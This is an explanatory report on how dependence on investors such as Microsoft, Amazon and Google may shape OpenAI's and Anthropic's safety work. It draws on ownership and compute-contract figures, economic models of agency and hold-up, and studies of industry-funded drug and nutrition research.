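# How dependence on a dominant investor shapes an AI lab's safety priorities

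## Which AI labs depend on which investors, and what counts as safety work

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models. The two largest that no technology company owns outright are OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Both present safety as part of their purpose. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and a nonprofit foundation still controls it. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Both labs get money, computing power and customers from a few large technology companies, chiefly Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which own part of them. Such an investor might push a lab away from safety work that takes time or reduces revenue, or the lab might drop that work unasked to keep the investor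 happy. It is hard to establish whether either happens, because labs and investors keep most of their dealings private.

Labs take outside money because they pay for computing power long before customers pay for the resulting model. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2025. In the first half of 2026, these costs were 55% of its $16.3 billion revenue. Anthropic had committed to the capacity in advance, and its revenue then grew faster than these costs. OpenAI has similar needs, which it listed as "compute, distribution, and capital" when it announced $110 billion of new investment in February 2026 (*Scaling AI for everyone*, 2026).

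Few companies own enough data centres to fill such orders. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) lists about $300 billion of signed contracts for AI computing each for Oracle and Microsoft, and $248 billion for Amazon. Its count takes contracts at face value and includes upper limits. Labs therefore seek computing capacity and capital from much the same companies.

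A purely financial investor, such as a pension fund, gains only through the value of its shares. A strategic investor also does business with the lab, as cloud supplier, reseller or competitor, and that business can matter more than the shares. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the three months to September 2026. That was about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue, and more than Xbox or search and advertising brought in. In the year to June, Microsoft booked net gains of $6.5 billion on its OpenAI investments, mostly a one-off accounting gain from OpenAI's restructuring. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because revenue is not profit. But the revenue gives Microsoft a reason, which a pension fund lacks, to care how much computing OpenAI buys in a given quarter.

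A strategic investor's interests are harder to infer when it also competes with the lab. *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* (Siegler, 2026) describes the large stakes as hedges on the investors' own AI work. Google, for example, owns part of Anthropic and sells Gemini in competition with Claude. If Anthropic delayed a model release, Google could lose as a shareholder but gain as a competitor.

An investor is dominant if losing the money, computing power or sales it provides would seriously harm the lab. Voting share is not part of the definition because Amazon and Google hold large stakes in Anthropic but have almost no votes.

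### Who owns what in December 2026

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). A day later, Anthropic (2026) announced that the offering had closed. The company sold about 1.1 billion new shares at $83 each, raising $91.6 billion before fees. It raised another $26.0 billion by selling separate "Class N" shares to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Broadcom. Class N shares carry no votes, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes them as held mainly by "strategic business partners"; the founders control 50.1% of the general vote, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees, elects most of the board.

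The best figures for Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic are the company's own projections from November, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). The true stakes are probably a little lower, because Anthropic later sold 302 million more shares than it was offering when it made the projections. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Amazon caps its stake at 12%, and it is unclear how that cap fits with the projected 14.7%.

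OpenAI's ownership is less clear. The company submitted a confidential draft of its own share filing in June 2026, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, but it has not published one, so the figures come from its investors and the press and refer to different months. CentrumXP, a Polish technology site, reports that Microsoft's stake fell from 32.5% in OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring, and a post on bubbles.town gives the March 2026 level from Microsoft's quarterly accounts. Pritchard (2026) gives the figure for the OpenAI Foundation, the controlling nonprofit, in *Who Owns ChatGPT?*. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, paid the last of three $10 billion instalments on 1 October, according to Sina's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026). SoftBank's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026) discloses that it borrowed the whole July instalment. Amazon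 has paid all of its $50 billion, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*.

The figures for Microsoft's and the Foundation's stakes may be out of date. If neither bought shares in the 2026 round, issuing $110 billion of new stock at a pre-investment valuation of $730 billion would have reduced each stake to roughly 23%.

Other labs have no outside dominant investor, which makes them useful for comparison. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and owns all of it. Meta trains its models in-house, and its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, holds a majority of the votes. Elon Musk's xAI has merged into SpaceX, the rocket company he also founded and runs, as *$960 Billion* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) notes. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) lists SpaceX among the companies that supply, fund or host Anthropic, so the two groups of labs are not completely separate.

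| Lab | Holder | Share of ownership | Role besides owner | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft | About 27% (March 2026), probably lower now | Main cloud supplier | bubbles.town |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | About 26%, probably lower now | Controlling nonprofit; appoints the board | Pritchard |
| OpenAI | SoftBank | About 13% (November 2026) | Investment group | Sina |
| OpenAI | Amazon | Roughly 5% (July 2026) | Cloud supplier and sales channel | Insider Monkey |
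| Anthropic | Amazon | 14.7% (projected, November 2026) | Cloud supplier, sales channel, competitor | EconoTimes |
| Anthropic | Google | 13.7% (projected, November 2026) | Cloud supplier, sales channel, competitor | EconoTimes |
| Google DeepMind | Google | 100% | Parent company | – |
| xAI | SpaceX | Merged into SpaceX | Parent company, run by the lab's founder | 24/7 Wall St. |

### Cash, computing power and sales

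A lab can depend on an investor for cash, data centres or sales channels. Its need for one may shrink while its need for another grows, and Anthropic in 2026 is the clearest example of this.

Anthropic needs cash much less than it used to. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the October filing, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the company had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion on hand, and had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. The November share sales added about $117.6 billion before fees. An investor who refused to invest more would not do Anthropic much harm at present.

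Compute dependence, meaning reliance on an investor's data centres or chips to train and run models, has moved in the opposite direction. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, and AIStockWire counts $671.5 billion in signed contracts. The firmest part is the minimum that Anthropic owes three of its own shareholders whether or not it uses the capacity. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) puts this minimum at $276.2 billion: $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver, and it can leave any of the three contracts if the supplier fails to fix a material breach.

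These sums are large even for a company with that much cash. Computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic about $9 billion in the first half of 2026, and at that rate it would take about fifteen years to spend the $276 billion it has committed. The company has to grow fast to use what it has ordered. Mitchell Green of the investment firm Lead Edge Capital made much the same point before the offering, EconoTimes reported. The commitments matter for safety because a model delayed by six months brings in no revenue during that time, while the company still owes the same minimum payments.

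Some deals combine financing with computing. According to Rijo, Broadcom leases chips to Anthropic and has agreed to take up to $42 billion of the rent as interest-bearing notes, which makes Broadcom a lender to Anthropic as well as a supplier.

Anthropic's dependence on cloud companies for sales rose from 2023 to 2025 and fell slightly in 2026. Customers can buy Claude directly from Anthropic or through the cloud companies' online marketplaces, which bill the customer, keep a fee and pass on the rest. The marketplaces brought in 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025, EconoTimes reports. In the first nine months of 2026 the share was 44%, down from 48% in the same months of 2025. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors."

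OpenAI relies on different investors for different needs. Microsoft promised $13 billion in cash and had paid $11.9 billion of it by June 2026, according to CentrumXP. That is far less than the $250 billion of computing that OpenAI has agreed to buy from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. SoftBank contributes mainly cash, totaling $64.6 billion according to its *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI became less reliant on Microsoft for sales in April 2026, when the two companies revised their terms to allow OpenAI to offer its products on other clouds. DeepMind gets cash, chips and customers from one owner and has no other investor to turn to.

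Anthropic depends on Amazon more for some things than for others. Amazon could not leave Anthropic short of money in December 2026, but it could probably still hurt Anthropic badly by withholding computing capacity or by promoting a rival's model in its marketplace.

### Costly safety work

Labs use "safety" for very different activities, many of which even an investor who cared only about revenue would fund. A bank that buys an AI system, for example, wants it to keep account data confidential, resist malicious instructions hidden in web pages, and invent fewer facts. Work on those problems makes the model safer and easier to sell.

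Safety work is costly when it delays a release, uses scarce computing power or gives up revenue. For example, a lab might hold back a finished model for two months so that testers can check whether it would help someone make a biological weapon. It might reserve a fixed share of its chips for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, while paying customers wait for capacity. It might also refuse a lucrative customer because of what that customer plans to do with the model.

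The boundary is blurry, because two months of testing may also turn up faults that would have embarrassed the lab in front of its customers. A workable rule is to ask whether a lab that cared only about revenue would have done the same work, for as long and with as many chips. The costly part is whatever such a lab would have left out. By this rule, a rising count of safety papers or safety staff is weak evidence of costly work, because the extra effort may all have gone into work that customers reward.

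The costs of safety work also differ by investor. A cloud supplier earns as much from a chip used for an alignment experiment as from one used to serve customers, and under a minimum-payment contract it earns the money even if the chip is idle. A company that resells the lab's models loses sales when a release is delayed. Amazon is both a cloud supplier to Anthropic and a reseller of its models. Strategic investors therefore seem more likely to object to delayed releases and refused customers than to alignment experiments.

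### Agenda bias, outcome bias and evidence of steering

Money can distort research in two ways. Agenda bias changes which questions researchers study, and outcome bias shifts the reported results on a given question towards the sponsor's interest. A soft-drink maker that funds work on exercise and none on sugar produces agenda bias, even if every exercise study is honest. If it funds a study of sugar and weight that finds less harm than independent studies of the same question, the likely problem is outcome bias.

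An AI lab could show either agenda bias or outcome bias. It might show agenda bias by moving its researchers from the risk of losing control of advanced systems to the reliability of office software. It might also run the usual test for dangerous abilities but choose settings or wording that make the result look mild, which is outcome bias. Outsiders can look for outcome bias by repeating the test. Agenda bias is harder to catch because there is no study to check, and someone has to know what the lab would have studied with different backers. Most of the safety work that costs a lot is especially exposed to agenda bias, since the cheapest option for the lab is not to start it.

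The claim that an investor steered a lab is causal and needs support on three points. First, the investor must have wanted the change. An email, board minute or contract term is good evidence of this, but a commercial interest alone is weak evidence, because investors have many interests they never press. Second, the lab's conduct must then have changed, compared with what it did before or had promised to do. Third, the investor's influence must fit the facts better than any other explanation. A lab with a dominant investor also faces other pressures to launch early, including rival labs' releases, impatient customers, the founders' own ambition and employees whose savings are in company shares.

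This test excludes cases such as Mowshowitz's complaint about Anthropic's share filing. He argues that the company plays down in it both the dangers of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Such filings are written for people who may buy shares, so their presumed wishes may well have shaped the wording. But Mowshowitz gives no evidence of a request from Amazon or Google, and cautious wording is not yet a change in what the lab does. He also regards most of any such filing as boilerplate.

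This strict test will miss some real influence, because managers who act on a guess about what an investor wants leave no written evidence of it. Comparing labs can fill part of that gap. If founder-controlled labs with no dominant outside investor shorten their testing as often as OpenAI and Anthropic do, competition or ambition explains the practice at least as well as investors' money. If they shorten it less often, the evidence for investor influence is stronger, though a handful of labs can never settle the question.

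## What economic theory predicts

Economists have written little about AI labs and their investors but have long studied what happens when one party pays for another's work and the two want somewhat different things. The payer's influence can come from what it rewards, a legal right to decide, owning the results, or supplying something the other party can't easily replace. The classic models each examine one of these sources. Economists developed them with teachers, start-ups and drug companies in mind, so each model needs some adaptation before it applies to an AI lab.

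### Rewards for measurable work

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied a worker with several tasks whose employer can measure only some of them. In one of their examples, standardised tests measure how well a schoolteacher's pupils learn basic skills, but not their curiosity or creative thinking. They assume that effort on one task makes effort on the other more tiring, so a bonus for test scores makes the teacher work harder on basic skills and neglect the rest.

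If the tests measured basic skills without error, the best bonus would be

bonus = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

where B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of unmeasured effort that the teacher gives up for each extra unit of measured effort. Suppose the two tasks are equally valuable and an extra hour of test preparation costs 36 minutes of the other work. The ratio is then 0.6, and the best bonus is 40% of what it would be if basic skills were the teacher's only task. If the extra hour costs a full hour of other work, the best bonus is zero and the school should pay a fixed salary.

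An AI lab's revenue and release dates are easy to track, but it is hard to measure how much its alignment research has reduced a risk. An investor that ties its next payment to revenue would draw the lab's attention away from that research, even if the investor had nothing against it. Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedies are to weaken the reward for the measured task or to give the hard-to-measure tasks to different people, whose pay doesn't depend on output. A lab could apply the second remedy by creating a safety team with a guaranteed budget.

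In the model, the employer values both tasks and so has its own reason to keep the bonus low. An investor who would bear little of the loss from an accident has no such reason. Owning shares in the lab helps somewhat, because the share price reflects the lab's future reputation as well as this quarter's sales, whereas a reseller's fee depends only on current sales. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that strong rewards for output are safer when the person who earns them also owns the long-lived asset. They give the example of fast food, where franchisees keep at least 90% of their sales and managers of company-owned branches typically get no bonus.

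### Control, cash and hold-up

Aghion and Bolton (1992), in *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting*, asked who should make decisions when an entrepreneur with no money needs funding from a wealthy investor. The investor cares only about money, while the entrepreneur also cares about what economists call private benefits, such as satisfaction in the work. They can't write a contract that covers every future event, but they can agree in advance on who will decide. A founder's wish to hold back a model that she thinks is dangerous would count as a private benefit.

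*Financial Contracting* (Hart, 2001) gives an example in which a founder owns 10% of a project and an investor owns 90%. Continuing the project is worth $100 to the founder personally, apart from any money it makes. If continuing would lose $200, the two together do better by stopping. An investor in control would stop, but a founder in control would continue because her share of the loss is only $20. If continuing would lose $80, the two together do better by continuing, but an investor in control would still stop.

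Bargaining could correct either mistake if both sides had cash. A founder in control would agree to avoid the $200 loss in return for between $80 and $180, which the investor can afford. To persuade an investor in control to accept the $80 loss, the founder would have to pay between $72 and $92, which a founder without money can't do. Investor control is therefore a greater threat to the founder's aims when the company is poor. Bolton (2014) notes in *Corporate Finance, Incomplete Contracts, and Corporate Control* that an entrepreneur may do well to build up cash for such payments. Anthropic is no longer short of cash, so it could easily compensate Amazon for a delay that cost Amazon a few hundred million dollars.

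Aghion and Bolton conclude that control of a company should sometimes shift with events, going to the investor when money matters most and to the founder when private benefits matter most. Vauhkonen (2002), a comment on their paper, showed that this result needs an extra condition, but venture capital contracts fit the result fairly well. Hart reports a study by Kaplan and Strömberg of 213 investments in 119 young companies, in which investors took full control if a company did badly and gave up most of their control rights if it did very well. A lab with such a contract would lose control of its release dates to the investor when it was short of money, which is also when it could least afford a delay.

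The model counts only the gains and losses of the founder and the investor. This is a serious gap when the technology is dangerous, because a decision that is "efficient" for the two of them can still be terrible for everyone else. Bolton also concedes that the notion of private benefits is somewhat vague. He and Aghion first built the model on differences of opinion, with an entrepreneur who was more optimistic about risky investments than the investor. They changed it because other economists would not accept both that assumption and incomplete contracts in the same paper. The earlier version may suit AI labs better, with the investor as the more optimistic one. Founders and investors may be equally keen to avoid an accident but disagree about how likely it is.

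An investor with no formal control can still exploit gaps in a contract. Hold-up means using a partner's dependence to extract better terms after the partner has committed itself. Suppose a lab has written its training software for one supplier's chips, and switching to another's would cost $500 million. At the next negotiation, the supplier can demand almost $500 million in higher prices or other concessions, and the lab will still be better off agreeing than leaving. A long fixed-price contract prevents this only for the terms it specifies, and it may not specify who gets scarce new chips first.

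Either the investor or the manager can hold up the other. In Yerramilli's (2011) model, an investor with control can hold up the manager of a successful company. Letting the manager keep control after good results reduces that danger, but a manager who still has control when the company's prospects turn bad can hold up the investor by refusing to close the company.

A supplier with this kind of power would often rather take money than dictate a testing schedule. Hold-up seems most likely to hurt safety work when a delay costs the supplier more than the lab is willing to pay in compensation, or when higher prices leave the lab with less to spend on research.

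### Who owns the research and who chooses it

Aghion and Tirole (1994), in *The Management of Innovation*, applied the same reasoning to research that a customer pays for. The research unit and the customer both contribute to finding an innovation, but neither can describe it in advance, so they can't set a price and agree only on who will own it. If the customer owns it, the research unit has little to gain from success and makes less effort. If the unit owns it, the customer has to pay for a licence.

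The customer can end up owning an innovation even when ownership by the research unit would create more value. Suppose, for example, that the innovation would be worth $100 million, with a 20% chance of success if the customer owns it and a 35% chance if the research unit does, and that the customer would have to pay the unit half the innovation's value for a licence. Giving the unit ownership raises the total expected value from $20 million to $35 million, but the customer's share falls from $20 million to $17.5 million. The customer would therefore want at least $2.5 million up front to give up ownership. A research unit without cash can't pay that, so the customer keeps ownership and the chance of success stays at 20%.

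*The Control of Technology Alliances* (Lerner and Merges, 1998) found a pattern consistent with this theory in biotechnology, where research firms with more money kept more control rights. In a laboratory experiment, Kusterer and Schmitz (2017) had 576 participants play the parts of research units and customers. Ownership affected how much they invested and how they divided the revenue, as the theory predicts. But when participants could talk to each other, the customer's reluctance to give up ownership became less of a problem. Since AI labs and their investors talk constantly, the basic model may overstate this problem.

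In this model, ownership motivates people only through the money an innovation earns. Costly safety work earns little or none, so a lab that regained ownership of its AI models from an investor would not do more of it for that reason alone. The investor may see such work as a misuse of its money. *Contractibility and the Design of Research Agreements* (Lerner and Malmendier, 2005) describes a similar worry among companies that finance biotechnology research, that their partners will spend the funds on other projects.

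*Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) asks when a funder should let researchers choose their own projects. Scientists value that freedom and will accept lower pay for it, but they may then pursue questions with no commercial use. A company can direct them to profitable questions if it pays them more. The paper treats academia as a binding commitment not to interfere with researchers' choices. This commitment doesn't have to involve public funding, as *Why Academic Freedom?* (Organizations and Markets, 2010) points out.

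Giving researchers the freedom to choose their own work costs the funder least at an early stage. An idea that will be worth $1 billion if it survives ten steps, each with an even chance of success, is worth about $1 million before the first step and $500 million before the last. If free researchers took the commercially useful route only half the time, their freedom would cost the funder about $0.5 million at the first step and $250 million at the last. The funder can save on salaries by offering this freedom, which can justify losing $0.5 million but hardly $250 million.

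On this account, a lab's researchers should lose freedom as their work gets closer to a product that sells, whether or not the lab has a dominant investor. That makes agenda bias harder to trace to investors, because OpenAI and Anthropic took on large investors in the same years that their products began to earn large revenues. The account also suggests that a manager's informal promise to leave safety researchers alone is weakest when their work becomes commercially valuable.

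### Dependence without ownership

The organisation theorists Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik argued in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978) that an organisation tends to comply with whoever supplies the resources it needs, and that ownership is only one of several ways to control a resource. The supplier's power depends on how important the resource is, how freely the supplier can decide who gets it, and how few alternatives there are. Frontier labs depend heavily on computing power, its suppliers have wide discretion over who gets it, and there are few alternatives. By this reasoning, Amazon and Google can influence Anthropic with almost no votes, while a pension fund with the same number of shares can't.

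Dependence usually runs both ways, however, and an investor's influence depends on how much more the lab needs the investor than the investor needs the lab. OpenAI brings in about 11% of Microsoft's revenue, so Microsoft would hurt itself by cutting off OpenAI's computing. A lab can also reduce its dependence by adding suppliers. If Pfeffer and Salancik are right, an investor's influence should fall when the lab finds a second source of chips, even if the investor's stake stays the same. This prediction is useful because outsiders can sometimes see when a lab gains a supplier. But Pfeffer and Salancik make their argument without equations, and they explain which party can get its way but not what that party will ask for.

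### Who pays for accidents

An investor's wishes depend partly on whether an accident would cost it money. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that provides an AI model to several competing businesses. In one example, the businesses are travel agencies with chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, this hurts the agency's reputation but not the provider's.

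Events follow a fixed order. The provider decides how much safety training to do, and each agency then negotiates a fee for using the model. Each agency can add safety training of its own before they all compete for customers. An agency's cost for each unit it sells is

cost = a + b / (safety data)^β

where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the size of the penalty for imperfect safety training, and β governs how fast more training data reduces that penalty.

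Competition makes the agencies spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and lets it take customers from rivals, but the industry gains nothing when a customer switches agencies. Under Tsoy's formulas, with five agencies, fairly similar services (0.5 on his similarity scale from 0 to 1) and β = 1, agencies training their own chatbots would use about 53% more safety data than would maximise joint profit.

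The provider, by contrast, does too little safety training. The training benefits every agency, but the provider negotiates its fees afterwards and keeps only part of the gain. This is a form of hold-up, in which customers benefit from money the provider has already spent. When the agencies also train their own chatbots, a provider that captures half of the gain through subscription fees, and whose data carry over only moderately well to the agencies' tasks (an exponent of 0.5), does about a quarter of the safety training that would be best for the industry. The agencies as a group would pay for more, but each bargains separately.

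A strategic investor can be in the agencies' position. Microsoft builds OpenAI's models into its own software, so its customers may blame Microsoft when a model misbehaves. Microsoft also owns part of OpenAI, so it shares in whatever OpenAI gains from safer models. Such an investor may well want more safety work on ordinary faults than the lab would choose alone. But Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, and the safety training in his model makes the product more profitable to use. He says little about costly safety work that mostly benefits people who neither buy nor sell the product.

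### A worked example

Suppose a lab has a finished model and is considering delaying its release for more testing. The delay would cost the lab $200 million and its investor's cloud business $300 million. It would also reduce the chance of a $100 billion accident by one percentage point. If the accident happened, the lab would have to pay $10 billion of the damage. On average, the delay saves the lab 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million, and saves others 1% of the remaining $90 billion, or $900 million. The delay is worthwhile overall because it prevents $1 billion of expected damage at a cost of $500 million.

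Whether it happens depends on who decides and which costs they count. In the table, w is the weight the lab gives a dollar of harm to others relative to a dollar of harm to itself, and L is what the accident would cost the investor's own business, in millions of dollars. The investor owns 25% of the lab, so it bears $50 million of the lab's costs and receives $25 million of its savings.

| Who decides | The delay is worthwhile if ($ million) | Result |
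|---|---|---|
| Lab, on profit alone | 100 > 200 | No delay |
| Lab that also counts others' harm | 100 + 900w > 200 | Delay if w is above 0.11 |
| The same lab, if it must make good the investor's loss | 100 + 900w > 200 + 300 | Delay if w is above 0.44 |
| Investor with 25% of the lab | 25 + 0.01L > 50 + 300 | Delay if L is above $32.5 billion |

The standard worry about dominant investors applies to a lab that cares only moderately about other people. Such a lab would test for longer if it were independent, but would release the model at once if it had to compensate its investor. With a weight of 0.3, for example, the delay is worth $370 million to the lab, which is more than its own cost of $200 million but less than the combined cost of $500 million.

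The investor can instead have reason to press for more testing than a profit-seeking lab wants. If the accident would cost the investor's business $50 billion, the investor gains $175 million from the delay, while the lab, counting only profit, loses $100 million. The threshold of $32.5 billion is high but not absurd for a company of Microsoft's size. Bishop's figures imply that Microsoft takes in roughly $360 billion a year, so the threshold is a little more than one month's revenue. An accident might cost it that much by driving business customers away from its other products or bringing strict new regulation.

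The threshold also depends on the supply contract. If the contract guaranteed minimum payments, the delay might cost the cloud business nothing, and the investor would then favour the delay if it stood to lose more than $2.5 billion from the accident. If the investor also competed with the lab and gained $100 million in sales of its own AI model during the delay, the original threshold would fall from $32.5 billion to $22.5 billion.

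Economic theory doesn't settle whether a dominant investor makes a lab more or less cautious. Fulghieri and Sevilir (2009) summarise a model by Hellmann in which a strategic investor's other business can help a start-up but also creates a conflict of interest. In their own model, a company invests in outside research to get ahead of its rivals, and this is most valuable where competition is strong. Competition in AI seems strong, which gives investors a reason to want speed. A large brand with a lot to lose gives them a reason to want care, and the balance can differ between investors and between decisions.

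### Pressure without instructions

An investor can affect what a lab does without asking for anything. In Tsoy's model, the provider cuts its safety training before negotiating any fees, because it can foresee how the negotiations will go. A lab's managers can reason the same way about the next supply contract or funding round.

Suppose that the investor in the worked example has never mentioned testing, but the lab's managers think there is a 50% chance that the investor will recover its $300 million loss through harsher terms when the contract is renewed. They add an expected $150 million to the cost of the delay, which raises the minimum weight the lab must place on harm to others to justify the delay from 0.11 to 0.28. A lab with a weight of 0.2 would drop the extra testing, and no email or board minute would record the reason.

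Formal rights don't reliably show how much of this kind of influence an investor has. Dessein's *Information and Control in Ventures and Alliances* models an entrepreneur who knows more about the venture than the investor does and can give up control rights to signal that their goals align. As this knowledge gap widens, the investor receives more formal control but interferes less. An investor that never uses its strong rights may therefore agree with the lab, but the lab may also be avoiding any decision that would provoke the investor.

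Managers acting on a guess can misjudge what a dominant investor wants. A lab that assumes all investors want speed might release a model early to please an investor with $50 billion at stake who would have welcomed a delay.

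## Comparisons of drug and nutrition studies by who paid for them

Theory doesn't settle which way a dominant investor pushes, so it helps to look at fields where companies have long paid for research. Researchers usually collect published studies on a subject, sort them by funder and compare the groups. They compare topics to test for agenda bias, and results on the same question to test for outcome bias. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains that drug trials suit this method because most reports name the funder and trials in one area tend to be alike. Researchers have published hundreds of such comparisons since the mid-1990s. They often describe industry money as if it were a treatment and the soundness of the research as the outcome, even though companies choose which research they fund, unlike drug trials, which assign treatments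 at random.

### Which questions companies pay for

In 2018, Alice Fabbri of the University of Sydney and three colleagues reviewed studies from any field on whether industry sponsorship affects the questions researchers ask. They searched three databases and excluded work that dealt only with methods, results or conclusions. At least two of them screened each article. They grouped the resulting 36 articles by theme without calculating an overall effect. In 19 of the 36, industry favoured research on things it could sell, according to the University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018). The other 17 don't count against this finding because they were different kinds of study: seven analysed internal company documents, and ten surveyed or interviewed researchers.

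Medical companies preferred to fund work on drugs and devices, and food companies preferred work on single nutrients, which they can add to a product and advertise. Internal documents from tobacco, alcohol, sugar and mining companies describe plans to build research agendas that would support the companies' policy positions and protect them in court, and to spread those agendas through conferences and committees. These documents are better evidence of steering than any count of topics because they show what the companies wanted. Lisa Bero, one of Fabbri's co-authors, gave an example of what she calls "distracting research" at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023). Five tobacco companies funded a centre for research on indoor air. None of its peer-reviewed projects dealt with second-hand smoke, but some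 examined whether carpets gave off harmful fumes or whether office plants improved the air.

Fabbri, Bero and a third colleague also tried to trace what food companies had paid for. They searched the websites of ten of the largest, but only Coca-Cola and Mars listed their projects in enough detail. The 37 projects they could follow had led to 204 publications by the end of 2016. Akl and Khamis (2019) note in *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* that about 40% of these dealt with physical activity and about 10% with highly processed foods. These findings mostly concern Coca-Cola, since Mars accounted for only 24 of the publications, 23 of them about nutrients. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether publicly funded obesity researchers study exercise any less.

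Two earlier studies did compare funders, but their results were weaker. *Study sponsorship and the nutrition research agenda* (Fabbri, Chartres and colleagues, 2017) examined 213 randomised trials on obesity from 17 systematic reviews. Two thirds of the trials sponsored by food companies tested changes to specific nutrients. But nutrients were a common subject across all the trials, of which 44.2% tested a change in nutrients as part of a lower-calorie diet, 11.3% tested foods and 0.9% tested whole dietary patterns. The paper also reports that 33.1% of industry-funded trials addressed dietary behaviours, compared with 66.9% of the others. Those figures add up to exactly 100%, so they may instead show how the trials of dietary behaviour were divided between the two kinds of funder, in which case they would be much weaker evidence of what each funder prefers.

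The second study, by Fabbri, Chartres and Bero (2017), covered 121 cohort studies, which follow groups of people over time without assigning them a diet. It found no statistically significant difference in topics by funder, but only about ten of the studies (8.3%) disclosed food-industry money. About 17% of all the studies focused on specific nutrients. If the independent studies did so at that rate, five of the ten industry-funded ones would have had to do the same for a standard test to detect a difference. The result therefore rules out a huge skew but not a moderate one.

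Some researchers have argued that commercial ties haven't significantly skewed university research. Testoni, García Carrillo and colleagues (2021), in *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?*, cite several such studies. They object that these studies rely on interviews, surveys or case studies, when researchers may not notice what influences them. The objection is reasonable, but it applies equally to the ten surveys and interview studies in Fabbri's review.

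Testoni and colleagues analysed 95,415 papers published between 1999 and 2018 in the 30 most-cited health journals. Large drug companies such as Roche and Merck were among the 200 institutions that published most often. Molecular biology accounted for 40% of the most frequent terms, compared with 1% for the pathogens and carriers behind recent epidemics. They conclude that drug companies help set the research agenda. But they didn't compare papers by funder, so public agencies that favour molecular biology could also have produced this pattern.

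The closest parallel to AI is research on social media, where companies also control a digital product that outsiders want to study. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) finds that half of the social media papers in top journals have ties to industry through earlier funding, collaboration or employment, and that most of these ties are undisclosed. Papers with ties focus less on the effects of platform-wide features. But the ties belong mainly to a small group of scientists with long-lasting industry relationships, who may have preferred other topics from the start.

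### How results differ by sponsor

There is more evidence on outcome bias. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that evaluates medical evidence, combined 75 papers that had compared drug and device studies by sponsor. Together they covered more than 8,000 trials. The review reports risk ratios, which divide how often something happens in industry-sponsored studies by how often it happens in other studies. A ratio of 1 means no difference. If half of the other studies favour a drug, a ratio of 1.27 means that about 64% of industry-sponsored studies do.

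| What the review compared | Papers | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the treatment works | 25 | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | Moderate |
| Favourable results on harms | 4 | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) | Very low |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 29 | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | Low |
| Satisfactory blinding | 13 | 1.25 (1.05 to 1.50) | – |
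| Agreement between results and conclusions | 6 | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) | – |

The result on harms matters most for AI, because a test for dangerous abilities resembles a test for side effects more than a test of whether a drug works. It is also the least certain result, because it comes from only four papers, too few to show whether industry studies differ from the others. Cochrane describes the two groups as similar, but the confidence interval runs from a third fewer favourable results in industry studies to almost three times as many.

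The review found that industry studies were no worse than others on most standard measures of quality. They did not differ in how researchers randomised patients, concealed the allocation, followed patients up or selected outcomes to report. Industry studies did better at blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who gets which treatment. Lundh and colleagues conclude that sponsorship causes a bias that the usual checks miss. A sceptic could argue instead that if industry trials are at least as well run, their results may be better because their drugs are better.

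Trials can be biased in ways that those checks would miss. Akl and Khamis cite a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared the sponsor's drug with a placebo, another drug from the same company or a different dose of the same drug. Such a trial can be properly randomised and blinded and still avoid the comparison that the company might lose. Checks on the quality of published trials also can't detect results that were never published. Bero told the National Academies workshop that seven of 19 industry-sponsored trials of the drug gabapentin for nerve pain never appeared in print.

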